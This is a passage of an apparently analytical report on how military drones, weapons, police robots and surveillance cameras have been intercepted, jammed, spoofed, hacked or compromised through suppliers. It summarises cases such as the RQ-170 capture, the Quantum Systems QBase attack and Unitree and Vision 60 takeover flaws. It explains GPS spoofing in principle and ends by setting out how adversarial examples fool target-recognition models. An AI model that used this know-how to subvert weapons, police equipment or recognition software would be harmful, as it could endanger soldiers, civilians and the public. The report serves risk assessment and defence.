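*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training, better design and better procedures. The aircraft experiments suggest changing the procedure so that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. This would be slower, and impossible for someone who has to review dozens of targets in a shift.

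An army or police force could also measure how well human approval catches mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Similarly, a targeting centre could add the files of known civilians to its reviewers' queue during exercises. In the illustrative example, reviewers would wrongly approve 70 of every 100 such files.

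## How military drones and weapons have been interfered with

Outsiders have watched video from military drones, sent drones off course and put malicious software on the computers that support them. The power they gained depended on whether they reached a radio link, the navigation or the software on the ground.

### Watching a drone's video

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been recording video from Predators, remotely operated American drones that could carry missiles. American troops had found recordings on a captured militant's laptop in 2008 and on other laptops the next year. Part of the video link had no encryption, so the militants could watch the video with software that cost as little as $26.

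Officials confirmed the interception but said they had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight. A Predator received commands over one channel and sent back pictures over another, so people who intercepted the pictures couldn't fly the aircraft, though they could see whether its camera was on them and leave if it was.

According to the Journal, the Pentagon had known about the flaw since the 1990s campaign in Bosnia, but assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to exploit it. The repair was also slow, and Wired reported in 2012 that at most half of the Predators and Reapers, which are larger armed drones, sent fully encrypted video.

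Allies also spy on each other's drones. The Intercept reported in 2016, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence had used a base in Cyprus to collect video from Israeli drones. This fits the argument that intruders often prefer spying to firing weapons.

Many small drones in Ukraine send analogue video that anyone nearby with the right receiver can watch. Some soldiers carry detectors that show them the view from an approaching enemy drone. Taking control of a drone is harder than watching its video or jamming its radio link, because the attacker has to send commands that the drone accepts. Jamming only requires enough noise on the right frequencies. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both rely heavily on jamming, and both have responded to it with attack drones that receive commands through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio.

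### How jamming and spoofing mislead a drone

A satellite-navigation receiver works out where it is from the time that radio signals take to reach it. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time of sending. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, to find its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix its position if it had a perfect clock. Its clock is not perfect, so it needs a fourth satellite to work out the clock's error as well. For each satellite it solves the equation:

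measured travel time × speed of light = true distance + (clock error × speed of light)

A timing error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) in one satellite's signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. If all the signals arrived one microsecond late, the receiver would treat the delay as an error in its own clock, and its calculated position would stay correct.

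GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. A jammer 20 kilometres away is 1,000 times closer, so if it transmitted with the same power, its signal would arrive a million times stronger. A jammed drone can usually detect that it has lost the satellite signal and switch to motion sensors, but small errors in those sensors build up as it flies.

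Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver still produces a position. Suppose a drone is hovering over a base, and false signals make it appear to drift east at one metre a second. The autopilot compensates by flying west at the same speed. After ten minutes the drone is 600 metres west of the base, although its instruments show that it hasn't moved.

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated GPS spoofing outdoors for the US Department of Homeland Security. They sent false GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone from more than half a kilometre away. The signals made the drone's receiver show that it was climbing, so it descended towards the ground until a safety pilot took over.

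The team used the university's own drone, which relied on the civilian GPS signal. Anyone can imitate that signal because its format is public. Military receivers can use an encrypted signal that is much harder to fake, though a jammer can still drown it out. The test is good evidence about cheap drones with civilian receivers, including many that armies fly, but weaker evidence about expensive military ones.

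### The American drone that landed in Iran

In December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone, and soon showed a largely intact aircraft on television. The drone was unarmed and remotely operated, with an autopilot. President Barack Obama said that the United States had asked for it back, but the two governments disagreed about how it had ended up in Iran.

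An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that his side had jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

Iran's capture of the drone is confirmed, but the engineer's claim that his team spoofed it is not. The Texas test six months later made his account a little more believable. However, the team would have had to fool a military aircraft that probably had encrypted navigation, motion sensors or both. The drone's good condition suggests that it did not crash violently, although it might have glided down after a fault. Iran had an obvious reason to boast, and the United States had a reason to deny that an enemy had outwitted it.

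### Lost and diverted weapons in Ukraine

The evidence for jamming is much better. Drones from the German company Quantum Systems had worked well for Ukraine for months, finding Russian tanks and soldiers. In late 2022 they began to fall out of the sky on their way back from missions, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę*. Ukraine's defence ministry wrote to the company and demanded a solution. The company's engineers found that Russian jamming was blocking the satellite signals, so the drones got lost and crashed. The company added software that acted as a second pilot, and let operators land the drones by hand with a games controller.

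Researchers at RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. Jamming also affects artillery shells such as the Excalibur, which is semi-autonomous and uses GPS to steer itself to coordinates chosen by the gun crew. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments, fewer than one in ten Excalibur shells were still hitting their targets.

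A shell or drone that misses its target may hit something else. In November 2024 Ukraine's air force said that about half of the 188 drones Russia had launched in one night had disappeared from its tracking, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five others had flown towards Belarus, Russia's ally. These are claims by one side in the war. Russia's long-range attack drones mostly fly to coordinates that people set before launch, so a false position can send one far from its target. Ukraine could not choose what a diverted drone would hit unless it could steer the drone precisely.

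In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in southern Estonia, but nobody was hurt. The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service said it was probably a Ukrainian drone on its way to a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming had probably pushed it off course.

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland the following month. Belarus said that jamming had sent some of them off course, but the Polish government called the incursion a deliberate provocation and asked its NATO allies for formal consultations. A navigation failure could escalate a conflict in this way even if nobody meant to attack, because the country the drones enter may not believe it was an accident.

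### Software on the ground

In September 2011 the US Air Force found malicious software at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew armed Predator and Reaper drones. Wired reported that the software was recording the pilots' keystrokes and kept coming back after technicians removed it. The Air Force replied that it was a common program for stealing passwords, had infected a support network separate from the flight controls, and was more of a nuisance than a threat to operations.

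The infection is confirmed, but neither account suggests that an outsider flew a drone. If the Air Force was right, the software was an ordinary criminal program that wasn't meant for drones. It is still worrying that such a program could get so close to the people who were firing missiles.

Other reports about weapon software are less well supported. In 2015 the German trade magazine Behörden Spiegel reported that a German Patriot air-defence battery in Turkey had carried out unexplained commands, apparently after being hacked. It wasn't clear what the commands were, and the German defence ministry said it had no evidence that this had happened.

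The following year, the security company CrowdStrike claimed that Russian hackers had spread a tampered copy of an app that Ukrainian artillery crews used for aiming. The copy could have revealed where the crews were. CrowdStrike first linked the tampered app to the loss of more than 80% of one type of howitzer. It reduced that figure to between 15% and 20% after an objection from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, the think tank whose data it had used. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that hacking had caused such losses.

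### The attack on Quantum Systems

In October 2026 somebody attacked Quantum Systems itself. Its customers use a program called QBase to plan missions, monitor flights and process the information their drones collect. One of these is the Vector, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses and that the German armed forces call the Falke.

Quantum Systems has said little in public. According to dpa-AFX's *Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff*, the company announced on 12 November that it had detected an incident in late October and that an internal investigation had uncovered an active attack by "hostile actors". It said its staff had contained the threat with the authorities' help and the drones were safe to operate. A day later, a spokesperson said the whole fleet was flying normally, according to CNA's *Quantum Systems says grounded German military drones flying again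 after cyberattack*. The spokesperson confirmed that the Bundeswehr had grounded its drones as a precaution, but said no other customer had.

The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, summarising a report in Der Spiegel, says that intruders broke into Quantum Systems' network and put a program disguised as a QBase update on its internal servers. The false update then went out to the servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers. According to 72news.ru's *Бундесвер приостановил использование дронов Quantum Systems после кибератаки* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Quantum Systems had told customers about a malicious update file. If so, the company told its customers more about the attack than it told the public.

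Accounts differ on who detected the attack. Rzeczpospolita reports that controllers noticed an unscheduled update. TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* says the alarm came from inside the company, while TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* says that security inspections found the file on customers' systems. TechRadar also reports that the file never reached the aircraft. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, says only that there is no confirmation that the drones' onboard systems were infected.

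Antipov adds that nobody has revealed how the intruders got in, how many customers installed the file or whether the intruders gained lasting access to customers' networks. The company also hasn't said whether the file carried a valid digital signature, which would normally show that an update came from its maker.

An intruder inside QBase might have learned where an army planned to fly, or altered a route. TechRadar reports that the code could have let infected installations receive unauthorised instructions, but there is no public evidence that anybody used this capability. The Vector drone is unarmed, so an intruder couldn't have used it to fire weapons.

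The Bundeswehr stopped flying drones after the attack even though, as far as anyone knows, they still worked properly, so the intruders partly succeeded if they wanted to disrupt an army. The Financial Times reported that the grounding kept Quantum Systems out of a recent military exercise. TechRadar's headline calls the attack a failure, which is probably right if the aim was to spy on flights or control the drones. Mackenzie, Wacket and Hübner (2026) report in *Quantum Systems* that Germany's defence ministry would not comment and referred questions to the company.

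The grounding lasted at most about three weeks, since the company discovered the attack in late October and said on 13 November that the drones were flying again. Vignard had warned in 2017 that one incident might force an army to stop using every weapon of the same type while it investigated. Germany did this before any drone had behaved abnormally. It was the sensible choice in peacetime, but Ukraine would have found it much harder to stop flying reconnaissance drones for even a few days during a war.

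Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating unknown suspects, according to dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum*, and Germany's military counterintelligence service, domestic intelligence agency and cybersecurity agency are also involved. Quantum Systems said that attackers target companies like it because they support Ukraine. That suggests a Russian motive, but Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms* reports that the company did not say whether Russia was involved.

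### How far one supplier can spread an attack

Quantum Systems also supplies armed forces in Spain and the Netherlands, and Antipov says surveyors use a version of QBase with the company's civilian drones. One update server could therefore have exposed many organisations at once. Rzeczpospolita compares the attack with one in 2017, when a false update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries.

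Hacking a system that many users share can affect an army directly. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders got into a management network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Ukraine's forces used the company's satellite network. Viasat confirmed the intrusion, and the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack disabled far more devices than a truck-mounted jammer could have reached, but it did not affect any weapon's own controls.

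A single parts supplier can expose several drone makers at once. In July 2026 the Australian autopilot maker CubePilot took some systems offline after a security incident. Hollingworth (2026), in *Aussie UAS supplier warns of suspected cyber attack*, reports that CubePilot supplies guidance hardware to Ukraine. Defence Connect's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* says nobody had claimed responsibility. According to TecnoAndroid, attackers had tampered with the internet's address system to redirect the company's traffic. The redirection could in principle have helped them deliver malicious updates, but TecnoAndroid says nobody has confirmed that they did.

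In *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, Wyatt (2023) argues that faulty components matter more in an autonomous weapon because nobody is there to notice and correct the errors they cause. A soldier, by contrast, can notice that somebody has badly adjusted his rifle's sight.

The Quantum Systems case supports him only in part. If Rzeczpospolita is right, people monitoring the servers stopped the false update, and they could have done the same for a fleet without pilots. But they noticed it because it was unscheduled. If it had arrived with a routine update, they might have let it through, and a pilot who saw a drone behaving oddly would have been one of the last safeguards.

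### What security testers found

Armies also learn about flaws by asking specialists to break into their weapons. GAO's 2018 report on American weapons under development suggests this could be easy. One team made messages appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue playing. In another case, the intrusion alarm worked, but operators ignored it because it was always red.

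Developers often failed to fix known flaws. One test report found that they had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment. The US Government Accountability Office did not name the weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether any were armed drones. The tests are old, but they are still useful evidence of how institutions behave, because better encryption won't make a programme fix the flaws it already knows about.

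In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cuts prompted the Government Accountability Office's 2026 warning about weaker oversight, and the smaller office is likely to find fewer of the flaws in the weapons it tests.

### Whether anyone has turned an armed drone on its owner

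Interference has plainly cost armies drones, secrets and time. It is much harder to find evidence that an intruder commanded a weapon:

| Case | Type of system | What happened | Did an outsider control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, Iraq, 2008–09 | Remotely operated, could carry missiles | Confirmed interception of video | No evidence |
| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | Remotely operated with an autopilot, unarmed | Confirmed capture | Iran claimed it; the US denied it |
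| Creech, 2011 | Ground computers supporting armed, remotely operated drones | Confirmed infection | No evidence |
| Texas test, 2012 | Small civilian drone, unarmed | Demonstrated spoofing | Partly, in a test |
| German Patriot, 2015 | Air-defence missiles | Claimed hack, which the ministry denied | Claimed, without public proof |
| Russian attack drones, 2024 | Armed, flying to preset coordinates | Claimed diversion | Diverted at most |
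| Quantum Systems, 2026 | Reconnaissance drones, unarmed | Confirmed attack and grounding | No evidence |

None of these is a confirmed case of an intruder turning an armed drone against its owner's side. The Russian drones that flew towards Belarus come closest, but Ukraine did not claim to have aimed them at anything there.

These few cases can't show that hijacking has never happened. Armies may deny that their drones have been hijacked, and an army that hijacked an enemy drone might keep quiet so that it could do it again. But both sides in Ukraine like to publish video of their successes, and video of a hijacked drone bombing its own side's troops would be excellent propaganda. If hijackings were common, some convincing footage would probably have appeared by now.

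Even if nobody has hijacked an armed drone in this way in the 15 years since Iran captured the RQ-170, the yearly risk could be high. If the chance of at least one such hijacking were 18% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 15 years. The record therefore can't rule out the 0.5% yearly chance of a shared compromise in the earlier illustration, or a considerably higher one.

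The past may also be a poor guide because armies now own far more drones and attackers are improving. Germany's cybersecurity agency says that attacks are becoming faster, cheaper and more targeted, and that online scouting of possible targets has risen by almost 60%, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Lage „angespannt bis kritisch“: BSI warnt vor KI-gestützten Cyberangriffen*. Those findings cover all kinds of targets, so they don't show how much more likely an attack on a drone has become.

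## How police robots, drones and cameras have been broken into

Security researchers can buy many of the robots and cameras that police use but can seldom buy an army's weapons, so the public knows more about flaws in police equipment. For robots and drones, nearly all of that knowledge comes from demonstrations rather than real attacks. Criminals have, however, broken into cameras, police accounts and stores of evidence, and some of those break-ins did serious damage.

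### A robot dog that didn't check who was giving orders

The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot. A person operates it from a tablet, but it can also walk a set route by itself. Armed forces and security teams use it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Military.com reported in 2024 that the US Army had sent one to Saudi Arabia for tests with a rifle on its back. Use by ordinary police forces is harder to document.

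Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute, INCIBE, has published two sets of flaws in the Vision 60 robot. The worst flaw in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) was that the robot neither encrypted its commands nor checked who had sent them, so an outsider could impersonate the operator's tablet over Wi-Fi or a mobile network and take full control. INCIBE rated this flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity and two others 8.7 and 7.0. The robot's physical ports accepted any device plugged into them, and the control app contained log-in details for the robot.

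Three more flaws followed in July 2026, in a later version of the app. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), anybody connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch live video, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop (8.7). The second flaw let an outsider join the operator's session unnoticed (7.7). The third let an attacker cut the operator off and stop him from regaining control (8.7), which is serious if he is the one meant to stop the robot when something goes wrong.

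These scores measure how easy an attack would be and how much control it would give over the machine, not how likely an attack is or whether anyone would get hurt. The scale has an optional field for human safety, but it is blank in MITRE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the public record of the first July flaw.

An attacker would also have to be on the robot's Wi-Fi to use the July flaws, and so would normally have to be nearby. The log-in details in the app might once have helped, but they were in an older version, and INCIBE does not claim that anyone could combine the two sets of flaws.

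Neither advisory reported a fix, nor did Modern Robotics & A.I. in December 2026. Ghost Robotics may have given its customers a fix without announcing it. MITRE's record includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no attacks that used the flaw. But CISA made that assessment on the day the flaw became public, so it is only slightly reassuring.

### Robots that could infect other robots

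The Chinese company Unitree sells cheaper robots, and some police forces have started to try them. Nottinghamshire police in England have tested Unitree's Go2 robot dog, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Piacente says in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (2026) that some police departments use the company's G1 humanoid, but doesn't name any.

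In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of four Unitree robot models, including the Go2 and G1. The robots all used the same secret keys to protect their wireless set-up, and Makris had already published those keys. He and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot.

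According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), all of Unitree's models run software descended from the same code, so one mistake could affect both robot dogs and humanoids. Scharre feared this kind of shared compromise in weapons, though on a much larger scale.

Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree about the flaw in May, and they say the company stopped replying in July. They also tried to warn Nottinghamshire police before going public, but Makris said the force ignored them. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. The following May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described how the video maker Benn Jordan had got a Unitree dog to run commands of his choice through its Wi-Fi settings. This resembles the 2025 flaw, and his robot may have had old software. A police robot that nobody updates would have the same problem.

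The G1 also leaks information without being hacked. Piacente reports that an audit led by the robotics researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot sends data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree robots send data to servers in China, and that the data could include sound and video. A police force that took a G1 on a raid might reveal the location of the raid and who was there.

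In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers. One worked from the robot's own network and the other from Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth attack depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which gave the key that unlocked each robot to anybody with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

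Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also got one hacked G1 to attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether his attacks work on other Unitree models, so they may not affect the Go2 in Nottinghamshire.

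Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him for his work. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Laflamme says new firmware, released on 1 September, blocks the rest of the attack, though Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he hasn't checked this himself.

An infection that spreads by Bluetooth is probably more dangerous in a warehouse with 50 identical robots than in a police station with one, though a police robot might still pick it up at a trade fair or repair shop. Tampered updates could spread much further. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how Unitree protected its updates, which would let somebody alter one and have a robot accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect everything the company sold in February 2026, but no way of getting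 an altered update to other people's robots was publicly known.

### Police drones and a claim about the FBI

In 2016 the researcher Nils Rodday demonstrated that he could hijack a remotely operated, unarmed quadcopter of a model that police and fire departments used. The drone cost about $35,000, yet one of its radio links had weak encryption and another had none. Wired reported that an attacker could hijack it from more than a mile away.

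Two years later the security company Check Point found a flaw in the website of DJI, the Chinese company that makes many of the drones police fly. An intruder could have used it to enter a customer's account and see flight records, photographs and sometimes live video. DJI fixed the flaw before Check Point published it and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

In June 2026, as the football World Cup began in North America, the Iran-linked group Handala claimed to have broken into drones flown by the FBI. According to AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones* (2026), the group said it had had access "for months" to images of every suspect the drones had filmed. It also said that the drones used face recognition and read licence plates.

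The evidence was poor. The SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists and had circulated Handala's statement, found that at least one of the videos appeared unrelated. It dated from 2024 and showed software that an American police department had used with a drone after a tornado, Pulse Ghana (2026) reports. The FBI had confirmed that drones would help protect the stadiums, but that doesn't show that anybody hacked the drones.

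Handala has done damage elsewhere, so it would be rash to dismiss all its claims. DroneXL (2026) cites a report that Handala's attack on the medical company Stryker in March deleted data from more than 200,000 devices and forced some hospitals to postpone operations. Bloomberg (2026) reported in April that officials had classed a breach of the FBI that exposed sensitive law-enforcement data as a "major incident". Neither case is evidence that Handala broke into the drones. Even if true, Handala's claim is only that it watched video from the drones, and nothing in it suggests the group could fly them.

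### Open cameras and stolen passwords

Intruders don't need much skill when a camera has no password. In December 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that at least 60 cameras from Flock Safety, an American surveillance company, were open to anyone on the internet. The cameras could turn and zoom to follow people. Strangers could watch live video, download a month of recordings and change the settings. A reporter stood in front of some of the cameras and watched himself on his phone. Flock said it had set up a small number of devices wrongly and had corrected the problem.

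Wired reported in January 2025 that some of Motorola's licence-plate readers were broadcasting video and vehicle data openly, and that one in Nashville recorded nearly 1,000 vehicles in 20 minutes. Anybody who collected such records for a few weeks could work out when a particular driver left home. Motorola blamed the way some customers had set up their networks.

A stolen police password can expose far more than a single unsecured camera does. Many departments share their cameras with others across the country, so a password stolen from one officer can expose drivers who have never been near that officer's town. In November 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock because it didn't require customers to confirm their identity with a second step, such as a code. They cited data showing that criminals had stolen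 passwords for at least 35 customer accounts. Flock replied that 97% of its police customers had turned the extra step on. According to the lawmakers' letter, more than 5,000 police departments were on Flock's network, so the remaining 3% could be about 150 departments.

The theft of the passwords doesn't prove that anyone used them to search Flock's records, but criminals have misused other police log-ins. In 2024, two men pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a 2022 break-in at a federal law-enforcement database, which they entered with an officer's stolen password. Prosecutors said one of them tried to get control of a victim's Instagram accounts by using personal information to threaten the victim's family.

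### What intruders have done with police systems

Leaked locations have probably done the most harm. In 2025 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel had tracked an FBI official in Mexico City in 2018. He used data from the official's phone and the city's cameras to see whom the official met. According to the FBI, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential witnesses and informants and to kill some of them. The report doesn't explain how the hacker got access to the cameras, and somebody inside the system may have let him in.

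Criminals could also benefit from altering police evidence. At a conference in 2018, the researcher Josh Mitchell presented flaws in body cameras from five companies. With four of them, an attacker could download a recording, edit it and put it back without leaving a trace. The cameras didn't digitally sign their recordings. Some also broadcast a radio identifier that could have revealed an officer's location. None of the five cameras was sold under the Axon name. Axon is the largest supplier of body cameras in the United States, so the results may not apply to most American departments.

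Intruders have destroyed police evidence, but there is no well-known case of one secretly editing body-camera video. In December 2016 criminals infected a police server in Cockrell Hill, Texas, with ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays. The department refused to pay and lost body-camera, car and surveillance video, some of it dating back to 2009. Another ransomware attack, in Stuart, Florida, in 2019, destroyed so much evidence that prosecutors dropped 11 drug cases against six people.

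Ransomware has also disabled police cameras. Eight days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, it infected 123 of the 187 video recorders connected to police cameras in public places in Washington, DC. The affected cameras could not record for up to three days while the city wiped and restarted the machines. American prosecutors charged two Romanians, who had also been using the infected computers to send ransomware to other people. The attackers apparently wanted money, and the timing may have been an accident, but an outage that close to the inauguration could have helped an assassin.

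No intruder is publicly known to have made a police robot injure anyone. Laflamme says that a hijacker could turn off the G1's collision detection, and the robot weighs about 90 pounds, so it could badly hurt a child it walked into. Nobody has tried this on a person. An armed robot would be far more dangerous if the intruder could control the weapon as well as the legs. The flaws in the Vision 60 let an intruder control its movements and sensors, and INCIBE's advisories do not mention weapons.

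A false record might be a more likely cause of violence than a hacked robot. In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint and handcuffed some of them after a licence-plate alert for a stolen motorcycle from Montana, which had the same plate number as the family's car. No hacker was involved, but an intruder who altered a list of stolen cars could cause the same kind of stop.

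### Why local police are easy to break into

Much of this comes from the equipment itself. On 2 December 2026 a group of researchers called the Robotic Hacking Community launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main results, from data up to 16 November:

| Group of flaws | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed flaws of all kinds | 897 open to attack over a network or from nearby | 79.1% |
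| 255 flaws specific to robots | 167 open to attack over a network, with no log-in and no action by the user | 65.5% |
| The same 255 | 127 with confirmed evidence of a fix | 49.8% |
| The same 255 | 81 that could seriously affect people's physical safety | 31.8% |

In AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix. Robot makers therefore seem to be worse at fixing flaws, or at least at reporting their fixes, since a flaw without a confirmed fix may still have been repaired.

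The figures count flaws, so they don't measure what share of police robots is vulnerable. They also depend on what researchers chose to examine. Mayoral-Vilches said researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A company with few entries may therefore just have expensive products. The safety figure is the group's judgement of what could happen and isn't based on actual attacks. The security company VicOne helped to build the database, and researchers from a VicOne laboratory organise the group's robot-hacking event, according to CTFtime, which lists hacking events. VicOne may gain from greater alarm about robots, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

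Local police are poorly placed to deal with such flaws. In 2013, about half of American local police departments employed fewer than ten officers, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. A department that small is unlikely to have anyone who tests a robot before buying it or reads security advisories afterwards. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to keep them on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. These precautions are cheap, but a small department may not know it needs them.

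Paying more doesn't solve the problem either. The G1 that Laflamme hacked costs about $20,000. Ghost Robotics designed the Vision 60 for rough military work but left out basic checks on who was controlling it.

Small departments lack staff, so they let suppliers store their video and run their software. This is often sensible, because a large company can employ security specialists that a town can't afford. But it also means that one break-in at a supplier can expose many departments. In March 2021 intruders got into the systems of Verkada, a company that manages security cameras through the internet. The Federal Trade Commission later said the intruders had been able to view more than 150,000 of its customers' cameras, including some in police stations and jails.

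Such a break-in can even be accidental. In February 2026 an engineer who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller found that he could control about 6,700 other people's vacuums and see through their cameras, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. DJI's servers hadn't properly checked which machines belonged to him. He told the company, which released updates. There is no evidence that DJI's drones had the same flaw, but the same kind of mistake could expose a police drone that depends on its maker's servers.

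A shared cloud service also lets a supplier fix everybody's machines at once. When Unitree fixed its cloud service in July 2026, owners of the G1 EDU didn't have to do anything. But the firmware Unitree released in September protects only the robots whose owners install it.

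## Whether autonomy makes a weapon harder or easier to subvert

Supporters of autonomy point out that nobody can jam or take over a radio link that a drone doesn't use. Critics answer that a drone without a pilot acts on its software's interpretation of the camera image, and that an enemy can tamper with the scene, the software or the data behind it. Both are right, so whether autonomy helps depends on which weakness is easier to exploit and how much harm would follow.

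### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

An attack drone often loses contact with its pilot just before it hits. By then it is far from the pilot, low enough for trees and buildings to block the signal, and close to any jammer the enemy has put beside the target. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's.

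Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a "target lock", according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. This terminal guidance keeps a drone on its marked target when the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Drones linked through Starlink satellites can lose it too, because a steep dive may point the antenna away from the sky.

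Ukraine's drones are still semi-autonomous. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots fly them by hand until the last stretch. He adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

Jamming also encourages armies to automate navigation. A Ukrainian defence adviser says that Russia's long-range Geran drones now navigate by comparing the ground with stored map images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Zhluktenko says that some Ukrainian drones do something similar. Jamming or spoofing satellite signals has much less effect on such drones.

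Russia seems to have gone further in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 (The Week dated it to August), when a drone strike near a petrol station killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told The New York Times that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that software chose the exact target on arrival. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

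The experts noted that the Russian drones had no antennas for remote control. That alone doesn't prove that software chose the target, because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone could also follow a route programmed before launch. Code on an unencrypted computer module is better evidence, since the experts say it listed the kinds of object to attack. If they are right, Ukraine had no command link to jam, but the Russian operators also couldn't call the drones off if they learned that people were nearby.

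### Fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot

Armies can also resist jamming without letting the machine make any decisions. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video as light. Radio jammers don't affect the cable, and to send false commands an outsider would have to reach the cable or the equipment at either end.

These drones have spread quickly. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Idan gives a lower figure of 30% to 50% for some frontline units in early 2026. The two figures cover different units and dates, so both may be right. Idan also says that some of the drones can strike from more than 30 kilometres away.

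The cable has drawbacks. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, the fibre can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot. No drone could trail a cable for the hundreds of kilometres that a Geran may fly.

Jamming is therefore a good argument for autonomy in long-range weapons, and in groups of drones too large for an army to find enough pilots. It is a weaker argument for autonomy in short-range strikes, where a cable can give similar protection and still let a human approve the strike. An army that cites jamming as its reason for removing the pilot from a 15-kilometre strike should be able to explain why a cable wouldn't work.

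### How a pattern can fool a recognition model

When software chooses the target, an enemy can attack its ability to recognise things. A recognition model turns the pixel values of an image into scores for labels such as "lorry" or "empty road". During training, engineers measure how wrong the scores are with a number called the loss, and adjust the model to make the loss small. Somebody making an adversarial example leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. If x is the image, y the correct label, d the change and L the loss, the attacker solves this problem:

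choose d to maximise L(x + d, y), where no pixel changes by more than e

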